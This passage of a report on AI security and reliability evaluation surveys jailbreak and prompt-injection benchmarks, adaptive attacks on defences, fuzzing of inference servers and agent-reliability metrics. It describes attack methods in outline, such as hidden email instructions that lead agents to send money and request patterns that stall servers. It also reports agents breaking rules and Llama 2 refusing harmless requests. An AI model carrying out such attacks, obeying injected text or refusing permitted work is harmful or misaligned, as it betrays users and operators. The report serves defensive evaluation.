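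A success rate should therefore be reported with the number of attempts behind it. Chao and colleagues report both for attacks on Vicuna, an early open chat model. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded for 69% of requests after an average of 34 queries. A white-box attack reached 80% but used about 256,000 queries. Query counts can also leave out preparatory work. One attack needed only two queries on average, not counting the search that produced its starting text.

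### Refusal of harmful requests: HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. One neglected setting, the maximum length of the model's answer, could change the attacks' success rate by up to 30%. Their benchmark, *HarmBench*, from the University of Illinois, the Center for AI Safety and partners, fixes this limit at 512 tokens.

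HarmBench contains 510 behaviours that a public model should refuse, in seven subject areas that include cybercrime, harassment and copyright. Of these, 110 involve an image. Another 100 come with a supporting text, which makes it harder to get the same help from a web search. In a small check, one of the researchers took 20 items from each dataset and spent ten minutes per item searching the web for what it asked for. The searches succeeded for about half the items from two older datasets and for none of HarmBench's items with supporting texts.

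For each behaviour $y$, an attack method generates prompts $x_1$ to $x_N$. The model $f$ answers each one at temperature zero, and a classifier $c$ returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

The classifier is a version of Llama 2 that the team trained. For copyright, a program instead checks whether the protected text appears. A clear attempt counts as a success even if it is incompetent, so a malicious program that would not run still scores 1. The researchers wanted to measure whether safety training withstands attacks, separately from how capable the model is.

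HarmBench tested 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one attack. Within a model family, size made no difference to robustness between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, which points to training as the cause.

Researchers still use HarmBench's behaviours, although the models originally tested with them are now outdated. Nasr and colleagues used the behaviours in 2025 to test defences against jailbreaks, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training.

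JailbreakBench, from the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a plan for a sham charity is paired with a question about businesses that misused donations. The harmless requests help show whether a model resists attacks by refusing too much. Three of the four original attacks had success rates of 0%, 0% and 3% against Llama 2, but the model also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna.

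Llama 2 appeared almost perfectly secure against the first three attacks, but the fourth, which combined a hand-written template with random search, succeeded for 90% of the requests.

Chao and colleagues chose their scorer by experiment. Three experts labelled 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, and the team added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. A program that looks for phrases of refusal agreed with the labels in 56% of cases, GPT-4 in 90.3% and Llama 3 70B in 90.7%. The team chose Llama 3 because its parameters are public, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model. Llama 3 still wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless cases, so someone should read the flagged answers before relying on a low attack success rate.

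JailbreakBench's website has leaderboards for open and closed models and accepts new attacks and defences. The original results cover only four models, all from 2023 or early 2024, and do not indicate how current models would perform.

### How a lax scorer inflates the rate

One paper claimed that translating harmful requests into a little-spoken language jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, GPT-4's answers were mostly empty or incoherent. The earlier paper had counted an attempt as a success if GPT-4 did not refuse.

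Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, comes from the University of California, Berkeley. It has 313 forbidden requests in six categories, with factual answers that a person with internet access could write within an hour. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then marks from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The software rescales both marks to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

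An answer that does not refuse but earns only 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing has rescaled marks of 0.25 and 0.5, and its score is 0.375. A scorer that checks only for refusals would give the same answer a score of 1.

The team compared automated scorers with human ratings of 1,361 answers on the same scale. Matching refusal phrases gave scores that were on average 0.484 higher than the human ratings, almost half the scale. The StrongREJECT judge's scores were 0.012 higher on average, and those from HarmBench's classifier were 0.013 higher. That classifier did much worse in JailbreakBench's comparison, where it agreed with the experts in only 78% of cases. Many of its errors there were on the harmless lookalikes, so a scorer's measured accuracy depends on the answers used to check it.

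Part of the inflation occurs because many jailbreaks make the model less capable, especially those that disguise the request in an unusual encoding. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreak methods to ordinary exam questions, which GPT-4o had no reason to refuse. The methods that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower its exam accuracy most.

Most of the 37 methods scored low on the forbidden requests. The best single method averaged between 0.72 and 0.74 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. An attacker who could pick the best method for each request would average 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96, respectively. These three figures are probably a little high, because taking the highest of 37 scores favors those the judge mistakenly set too high. Even so, the average over all methods would badly understate what such an attacker can get.

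HarmBench measures whether a model attempts a forbidden task, while StrongREJECT measures whether its answer would help the attacker. StrongREJECT seems better for judging present harm. But a weak model can score well on it because its answers are useless, and a more capable successor that complied just as often would do more harm.

An attack's measured success rate depends on what counts as success. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, attacks on GPT-4o had a technical success rate of 60.9%, and 45.8% of them produced harmful content that someone could act on. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 40% and 0%, because its apparent failures were harmless reinterpretations, educational answers with caveats, or refusals that the scoring had missed. The paper warns that a regulator who saw only the technical rate would conclude that Claude fails 40% of the time.

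*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested newer models and counted an answer as harmful only when at least four of five judge models confirmed it. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attacks from the family that worked best against it, but still gave 1,315 confirmed harmful answers during the tests. The study also found that resistance can fall as well as rise from one version to the next, so a score for one version is poor evidence about its successor.

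### AgentDojo: useful work in the presence of hostile text

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), developed at ETH Zurich, measures usefulness and security together, because an agent that never opened an email would be immune to instructions hidden in emails but useless as an assistant. It has four simulated environments: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to send the attacker money. Combining every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases.

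A case runs in three steps:

1. The software fills the environment with invented data and puts the attacker's text where an outsider could have written it, for example in the body of an email.
2. The agent receives the user's request and works on it with its tools.
3. A program inspects the environment and checks whether the agent has completed the user's task and whether it has done what the attacker wanted.

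The researchers avoided a judge model because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo reports three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. If an agent has a benign utility of 80%, a utility under attack of 60% and a targeted attack success rate of 10%, it serves neither the user nor the attacker in the remaining 30% of security cases, so the attack success rate alone understates the harm to the user.

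In the first results, no model solved more than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases when the hostile text correctly named the user and the model. The rate fell to about 23% when the text named the wrong model or user. It also varied with the setting and the goal, from 92% in the Slack workspace to zero for a travel goal that required two unrelated harmful actions.

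More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. A low attack success rate can therefore be due to incompetence, which only the utility figures would show.

One defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted text. For example, an agent asked to summarise emails would give up the ability to send them. This cut the attacks' success rate to 7.5%, but it cannot help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of cases. A program for detecting injected text raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

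AgentDojo remains in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives its size as more than 900 combinations of tasks and goals, so new scores are not directly comparable with those from the original 629. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDojo to test guard models, which check an agent's actions before the tools carry them out. It also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes some third-party instructions that the agent ought to follow, so an agent that ignored every instruction in a document would do badly on it.

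### What a fixed security test can show

Nasr and colleagues, who work mainly at AI companies and ETH Zurich, broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

If 5% of a fixed set of attacks succeed, the system has a weakness and the best attack must succeed at least that often, but if none succeed, the tester has learned only that those attacks do not work. Chao and colleagues similarly note that attacks reused from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

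Fixed tests can also become less useful once developers train models on them. JailbreakBench publishes successful attack prompts, and Chao and colleagues hoped that developers would use them for training. A model trained that way may resist the published prompts without being much better against new ones. For example, in the HarmBench paper, Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against one attack, which then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B. The training helped less against other kinds of attack.

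A fixed benchmark is still worth running because many attackers copy known methods, and a product that fails against those isn't ready for sale. Rerunning the same attacks after an update shows whether an old vulnerability has returned. The harmless requests in JailbreakBench and the user tasks in AgentDojo also show how much a defence reduces a product's usefulness, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

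A claim that a defence resists a determined attacker needs to be tested against an attacker who knows the defence and has time to work on it. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all. A buyer may also care how hard the attack is. A defence that forces an attacker to spend a day using a cluster of graphics processors, instead of sending one message, might be enough for a restaurant's booking assistant, but hardly for a system that holds medical records. The most useful test report would state the attacker's knowledge, time and budget next to the success rate.

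### GRIEF: attacks on the serving software

All four benchmarks test what a model or agent does with the text it receives. Another program, the inference engine, runs between the users and the model. It queues requests, processes them in batches and stores intermediate results in a memory called the KV cache so that it can reuse them. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source engines. If an engine mixes up two users' stored results, a user can get a wrong answer even though the model is working properly.

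*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a tool built at the University of Maryland to find vulnerabilities in the software that runs LLMs for users. Fuzzing means repeatedly running a program with automatically varied inputs until it fails. GRIEF varies the timing and combination of requests from several clients, including cancellations and disconnections. The threat model assumes the attacker is an ordinary customer who sends only valid requests and has no special access.

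GRIEF keeps the sequences that strain the engine and varies them further, looking for crashes, long delays and changed answers. Rounding can also change an answer, so GRIEF replays a suspicious request under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. Rounding could explain the change if the original token had a probability of 48% in the replay and the new one 50%, but if the original had 0.1%, something in the engine probably went wrong.

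Brachfeld (2026), writing for the university, reports that the team had found 16 vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang by July 2026. Developers had confirmed 10, and four had received identifiers in CVE, the public register of software flaws. The May paper lists 15 vulnerabilities and two identifiers.

The faults fall into three groups. Some corrupted the answers to other users' requests. In tests with mathematics problems, the affected answers were fluent and well formatted but wrong. When the same requests ran alongside normal traffic, the answers were unchanged.

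Other faults let one customer slow down everyone else. In one experiment, the median wait for the first token was normally 12 milliseconds. Then one client sent the same kind of valid request repeatedly for 47 minutes, with never more than one in progress. The server reported no error during that time, but only 16 requests from the other clients received any output, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds.

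The remaining faults stopped the service altogether. GRIEF found one combination of valid requests that crashed SGLang after about two minutes of searching.

It is less clear how far private data can leak. Brachfeld reports that in some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. The May paper tested one data-corruption fault and found that the corrupted answers stayed identical when the attacker's prompt changed, which counts against direct leakage through that fault. Brachfeld's report may concern a different fault. The study was still under review in July. Its search used a very small model to save time, so the number of faults it found is weak evidence of how often they occur in commercial services.

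Tests of the model alone miss part of a system's security. A chatbot could refuse every harmful request in HarmBench and still give one customer an answer corrupted by another's traffic. Users would probably blame the model for hallucinating, and so might a tester who sends requests one at a time. To find the fault, testers have to test the deployed system with many simultaneous users. They also have to record the version of the inference engine, since an update to the engine can introduce or fix a vulnerability while the model stays the same.

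## Reliability across repeated runs

A system can also fail without an attack or a change to its input. An agent may complete a task on one run and fail on the next, and a benchmark that runs each task once cannot show how often this happens. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that ten journalists asked New York City's chatbot for businesses the same question in 2024 and got different wrong answers. Their study, from the Princeton group that also runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, measures how agents behave when the same task is repeated.

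### What engineers mean by reliability

Engineers define reliability as the chance that a system will work without failing for a given time and in given conditions. For example, a pump might have a 99% chance of running for 1,000 hours in water below 40 °C. To check this claim, a buyer has to know what counts as a failure (stopping, or only slowing down), how heavily the pump will be used and under what conditions the figure holds.

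In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the users, inputs and tools the system is meant for, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. Average accuracy on a benchmark measures only capability, or what the system can do. Under their definition, a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning is a failure, while an agent that notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the task to a person has behaved reliably. This definition is hard to apply because, as they also warn, a model's written reasoning may be a fluent account that played no part in producing the answer.

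Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can apply the engineering definition to agents yet. An agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may encounter any web page or instruction, so there is no fixed set of demands for calculating a failure rate, and the software around it keeps changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer measurable proxies for reliability and leave the formal definition for later. Their objection seems weaker for narrow products. For example, a bank whose agent only handles refunds could log the requests it receives and use them to estimate a failure rate.

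Robustness tests change the input, whereas the simplest reliability test repeats the same input. The Princeton team uses "reliability" more broadly and counts robustness as part of it. The reliability of a test is separate from that of the agent, and means that repeating the measurement gives the same result. Pan and colleagues note that agent rankings shift with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. An erratic judge model can give different scores to a perfectly consistent agent, while averaging over enough runs can produce a stable score even if the agent's behavior varies.

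### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Two measures describe what happens over $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, as in the calculation for repeated attacks, and pass^$k$ is the probability that all $k$ succeed. For an agent with a 70% success rate, El Filali and Bedar give a pass@3 of about 97% and a pass^3 of 34.3%.

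The appropriate measure depends on who checks the work. A programmer who asks for three versions of a function and keeps the one that passes the tests needs only one success, so pass@3 is the relevant measure. An airline whose agent rebooks flights without supervision needs every attempt to succeed. TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark, introduced pass^k for such agents.

pass^k is close to the engineer's definition, with a number of attempts in place of a number of hours. It falls quickly as $k$ grows. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure.

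On a benchmark with many tasks, testers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose agent A always succeeds at eight of ten tasks and never at the other two, while agent B succeeds 80% of the time at every task. Both have an accuracy of 80%. A's average pass^8 is also 80%, but B's is $0.8^8$, or 16.8%. A tester who pooled all the runs and raised the overall success rate to the eighth power would get 16.8% for both.

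### Eight successes in ten runs

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, and the tester wants to know pass^8. There are two common formulas, where $c$ is the number of successes and $n$ is the number of runs:

$$\left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^k = 0.8^8 = 16.8\% \qquad\qquad \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \frac{\binom{8}{8}}{\binom{10}{8}} = \frac{1}{45} = 2.2\%$$

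The first, which El Filali and Bedar use, is called a plug-in estimate because it replaces $p$ with the observed success rate. The second, a combinatorial estimate, is the share of all sets of eight runs, chosen from the ten, that contain no failure. Only one of the 45 sets qualifies, the one made up of the eight successes.

The same data produce two estimates that differ by a factor of more than seven. To see why, suppose the agent's true success rate is 80%, so its true pass^8 is 16.8%. The table shows what a tester would report after ten runs.

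| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | Plug-in estimate | Combinatorial estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 43.0% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 16.8% | 2.2% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 1.7% or less | 0% |
| Average over all results | | 28.7% | 16.8% |

The plug-in estimate is biased upward because a lucky result raises the eighth power far more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Its average is 28.7%, while the true value is 16.8%. The combinatorial estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions of the ten-run test is correct, but the estimate from a single test can be far off. About a third of testers would report 0% and about a tenth would report 100%. The standard deviation of the estimate is 30 percentage points.

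Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) use the combinatorial formula and this same example in *AgentWorld*, a testing framework from the payments company PayPal. They interpret the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, which would be true of an agent with a success rate of about 62%. Such an agent could succeed in eight of ten runs, but so could a much better one. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 44.4% to 97.5%, so pass^8 could be anywhere between 0.2% and 82%. Ten runs are too few to support a firm claim about eight consecutive successes, whichever formula the tester uses.

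Running an agent more times improves the estimate of its reliability, but slowly. Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each combination of a task and a simulated personality. When the task was to check whether a customer could have a refund, the agent failed once or twice in 16 runs, depending on the personality. Its success rate was therefore 0.94 or 0.88, and its pass^8, the estimated probability that eight runs all succeed, was 0.50 or 0.23. Because one more failure more than halved pass^8, it is risky to conclude that the agent copes better with one personality than with another.

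To claim with 95% confidence that an agent's pass^8 on one task is at least 90%, a company would need 228 runs without a failure. The calculation is the same as for certifying a failure rate. The agent's success rate per run, $p$, must be at least $0.9^{1/8}$, or 98.7%, and an agent with exactly that rate would complete 228 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that neither the agent nor its environment changes during the test.

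### How the Princeton study works

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing and found four recurring concerns. These became the dimensions of their framework, which has twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs of a task |
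| | Action mix | How often each type of action occurs in different runs |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions in different runs |
| | Resources | Costs, time and calls in different runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without tool failures |
| | Environment | Accuracy with and without changes to data formats and tools |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with original and reworded instructions |
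| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures |
| | Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the worst violation was, where there was one |

The difference between action mix and action order matters when something interrupts the agent. For example, an agent that fills orders might check the stock and then charge the card on one run, but charge the card first on the next. The action mix is the same in both runs. But if the agent stops after its first action, the customer in the second run may have paid for something that is out of stock.

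The ICML 2026 version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The team tested each model on two benchmarks, GAIA and TAU-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and a program compares each short answer with a reference answer. The team used only 26 of TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. In these tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings, and a program checks the final state of the database.

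The agents attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that differences between runs would come from sources such as rounding and server load. They could not do this for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so those models ran at their providers' default settings. Reasoning models and others were therefore not compared under entirely the same conditions.

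For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five variants of each instruction in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. One variant of a GAIA-style question reads "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". A separate program changed data formats, for example by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM or renaming the fields in a database response.

A third program made tool calls fail at random, with timeouts, server errors or missing data. It selected 20% of calls for a fault but, according to the published pseudocode, retried each one up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. An error would therefore reach the agent in only about 2% of calls ($0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$). This is a mild test, which may be one reason most models scored close to the maximum for fault robustness.

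### Outcome consistency on hard cases

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$C = (2p-1)^2$$

The score $C$ is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Two independent runs have the same outcome with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which ranges from 50% to 100%, and $C$ rescales this probability to range from 0 to 1.

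A preprint of the study from February 2026 got this calculation wrong, and its authors thank four readers for spotting the mistake. The formula divided the variance of the outcomes by $p(1-p)$, which equals that variance up to a constant factor. With five runs, it would have given every task with mixed outcomes the same value, $-0.25$, whether the agent had succeeded once or four times. Consistency figures quoted from the early version are therefore best ignored.

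Under the corrected formula, an agent that crashes at the start of every task has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, since they want to measure reliability separately from accuracy, and a fixed set of failures is easier to debug than a random one. But the score can fall when a model improves. If an older model fails a task in all five runs and a newer one succeeds in three, the consistency score drops from 1 to 0.04.

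The study also lists New York's chatbot as a failure that low outcome consistency would have revealed. But the metric records only whether each answer was right or wrong, so if all ten answers were wrong in different ways, outcome consistency would be 1. A tester would have to compare the content of the answers to detect the problem.

Estimating $p$ from five runs adds an upward bias. An agent that succeeds or fails like a tossed coin should score 0, but five tosses never split evenly. A split of three to two gives 0.04, four to one gives 0.36 and five to none gives 1. For $K$ runs, the average estimate is

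$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $K = 5$, this comes to 0.2. A reported score of 0.2 may therefore mean no consistency. The bias disappears when $p$ is 0 or 1, so it shrinks the gap between the scores of erratic and steady agents. A tester can remove it by calculating $(K\hat{C}-1)/(K-1)$, where $\hat{C}$ is the average score from $K$ runs.

### Small gains over two years

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly. Reliability rose moderately on TAU-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest this may be because TAU-bench has a limited set of tools and a closed environment, while GAIA gives the agent more ways to go wrong. GAIA's agents also browse the live web, so some of the variation between runs may come from changes in the web pages.

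Outcome consistency was low for all models, so agents often failed at tasks they had solved in other runs. The mix of actions an agent took was much more consistent across runs than the order it took them in. Costs also varied between runs, especially on GAIA, which makes it hard for a company to budget for an agent.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. A simpler explanation is that the formula gives a weak model full marks for tasks it fails every time. The researchers make a similar point about GAIA's hardest questions, on which some models scored higher for consistency, probably because they nearly always failed. This effect may also explain part of the gap between accuracy and reliability over time. Reporting pass^5 next to outcome consistency would help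 distinguish consistent success from consistent failure, because a task that a model always fails has a pass^5 of zero.

The models differed more in how well they handled reworded instructions than in how well they handled technical faults. Most leading models handled the rewording well on TAU-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. An agent that misreads a refund request still has only a few possible actions to choose from, whereas one that misreads a research question can run a completely different search.

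These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold, and the team warns that other scaffolds might produce very different profiles. The TAU-bench results also come from only 26 tasks. If the consistency scores of individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4, their average has a standard error of about 0.08, so a small difference between two models could be due to chance. Setting the temperature to zero may also make the models look more consistent than they would be in products, because products often use higher temperatures.

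### Knowing when an agent will fail

An agent that fails one time in ten is easier to use if it can indicate which tasks it probably got wrong. After each task, the researchers showed the agent its full history and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. They chose this method because customers of closed models can use it too. Reading a model's internal states or token probabilities may work better, but those customers generally can't access them.

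To calculate calibration, the software groups tasks by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, $\bar{y}_b$ is the group's success rate and $\bar{c}_b$ is its average confidence. Suppose an agent's stated confidence is 90% on 60 tasks, and it succeeds at 70% of them. On another 40 tasks, its stated confidence is 60% and it succeeds at 50%. The gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points and their weighted average is 16, so the calibration score is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84.

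Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is only 0.5, the same as guessing, because its confidence is the same for successes and failures. An agent that states 99% for every success and 98% for every failure has perfect discrimination. A company could use its scores to decide which cases to send to a person, even though the percentages would be badly wrong if the agent often failed.

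Both faults raise the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result. The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always states 70% scores 0.21. An agent that succeeded equally often but stated 95% for its successes and 30% for its failures would score 0.03.

Concern about failures that users can't anticipate predates the current agents. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). Earlier models often avoided questions they could not answer, while larger and more heavily trained ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. The newer models still made mistakes on questions that people find easy, so users could not assume that a simple question would get a correct answer. Those models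 are now outdated, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones fail.

The Princeton results show progress on calibration since then. Rabanser and colleagues report that recent models, especially Claude models, state confidence levels closer to their success rates. But in the appendix, they describe all agents as severely overconfident on TAU-bench, with only modest improvements in newer Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 is consistently underconfident.

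Discrimination improved on TAU-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Despite the improvement on TAU-bench, relying only on the answers with the highest confidence was no better there than choosing at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models' confidence was somewhat useful. So even when a model's average confidence has become more accurate, its confidence in individual bookings can still be a poor guide to which ones a person should check.

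Other researchers have recently looked for warning signs while a task is under way. Pan and colleagues describe research that uses survival analysis to estimate how long a model will go in a long conversation before it first contradicts itself. Abrupt shifts in meaning sharply raised the risk of a contradiction, and the method could give a warning before one occurred. The conversations were designed to put the model under pressure, so the warnings may work differently with ordinary users. Monitoring tools can also help a company undo an agent's actions quickly, but it is still difficult to work out from the logs what went wrong and where.

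### Why safety has its own score

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare disasters. If safety were averaged in, an agent that had deleted a customer's database could still score well because of its excellent consistency and calibration.

The researchers used GPT-4o to check each TAU-bench transcript for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount, access without an identity check or a change the customer hadn't asked for. Recent leading models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and most violations had low or moderate severity. The researchers list their reliance on a judge model as a limitation.

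Safety has two scores. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity looks only at the tasks with a violation and gives each a weight for its worst one: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The study then combines them into a risk:

$$\text{Risk} = (1-S_{\text{comp}})\times(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

Risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by its average weight. If one task in 100 ends with a deleted database, the risk is $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$. If four tasks in 100 end with a minor violation, the risk is $0.04 \times 0.25$, which is also 0.01. Few companies would regard these as equally bad. Keeping safety out of the overall score stops it from being averaged with other results, but the risk formula still averages severe violations with minor ones. A company concerned about the worst cases should ask for the number of violations at each level of severity.

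### Does greater capability make reliability redundant?

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. An agent that succeeds at every task is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always states 100% confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant in practice, since current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep making the benchmarks harder. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. An operator can block the tasks or send them to a person if an agent always fails at the same kind, but not if it fails at different tasks on each run.

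For outcome consistency, the objection is stronger than this reply implies. If $a$ is an agent's accuracy over all tasks, its average consistency must be at least $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. As accuracy approaches 100%, consistency must approach 1, so measuring it separately adds little.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability on the other dimensions. A model that is accurate on one set of instructions can be less accurate when they are reworded, and an agent that rarely fails may still give no warning when it does. Accuracy also doesn't limit the damage from a single failure. At 99% accuracy, a service that handles 10,000 requests a day fails 100 times a day, and its operator needs to know whether those failures are misspelt names or cancelled flights.

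Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone brainstorming with a model doesn't want the same ideas every time, and an agent that can vary its approach may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. The researchers reply that users of the framework can leave out or reweight metrics that don't suit their purpose. This is sensible for a company choosing a tool for itself, but when a seller chooses the weights, a buyer should ask for all twelve scores.

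The reliability an agent needs also depends on whether someone reviews its work before it takes effect. A coding assistant that gets 90% of its suggestions right can be useful, because a programmer reviews them and discards the wrong ones. An agent that issues refunds without review at the same success rate would get one in ten wrong, and a customer might be the first to notice the error.

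## Trustworthiness as a combination of properties

An agent that issues refunds has to be reliable, but it should also resist attackers, keep customers' details private and treat all customers fairly. Researchers call this combination of properties trustworthiness, but they disagree about which properties it includes. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) collects 18 proposed definitions of trust or trustworthiness for language models.

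*Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or thing being trusted. A patient may trust a chatbot because it writes warmly and fluently, even though much of its advice on doses is wrong, or ignore one that is nearly always right. User surveys measure trust, while test suites try to measure the qualities that would justify it, so evidence of customer satisfaction can't replace test results.

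### Four lists of properties

Three of the best-known lists come from test suites. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) scores eight properties. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 600 papers and proposes eight principles, but tests only six because transparency and accountability are difficult to benchmark. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrustGen, a test suite led by some of the TrustLLM researchers. It has seven dimensions, which split into 13 finer ones for language models. A fourth list, with seven categories, comes from a 2023 survey by Liu and colleagues.

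| Property | DecodingTrust | TrustLLM | TrustGen | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | No | Yes | Yes | Part of reliability |
| Harmful output | Toxicity only | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Misuse by attackers | No separate score | Part of safety | Part of safety | Yes |
| Fairness | Two scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness | Three scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part of safety |
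| Ethics or social norms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explaining answers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Transparency, accountability | No | Principles only | Guidelines only | No |
| Advanced AI risk | No | No | Yes | No |

None of the three suites has a dimension for consistent results over repeated runs. Only Liu and colleagues mention consistency, as part of their reliability category. A model could therefore have a high trustworthiness score and still fail a task it completed in an earlier run.

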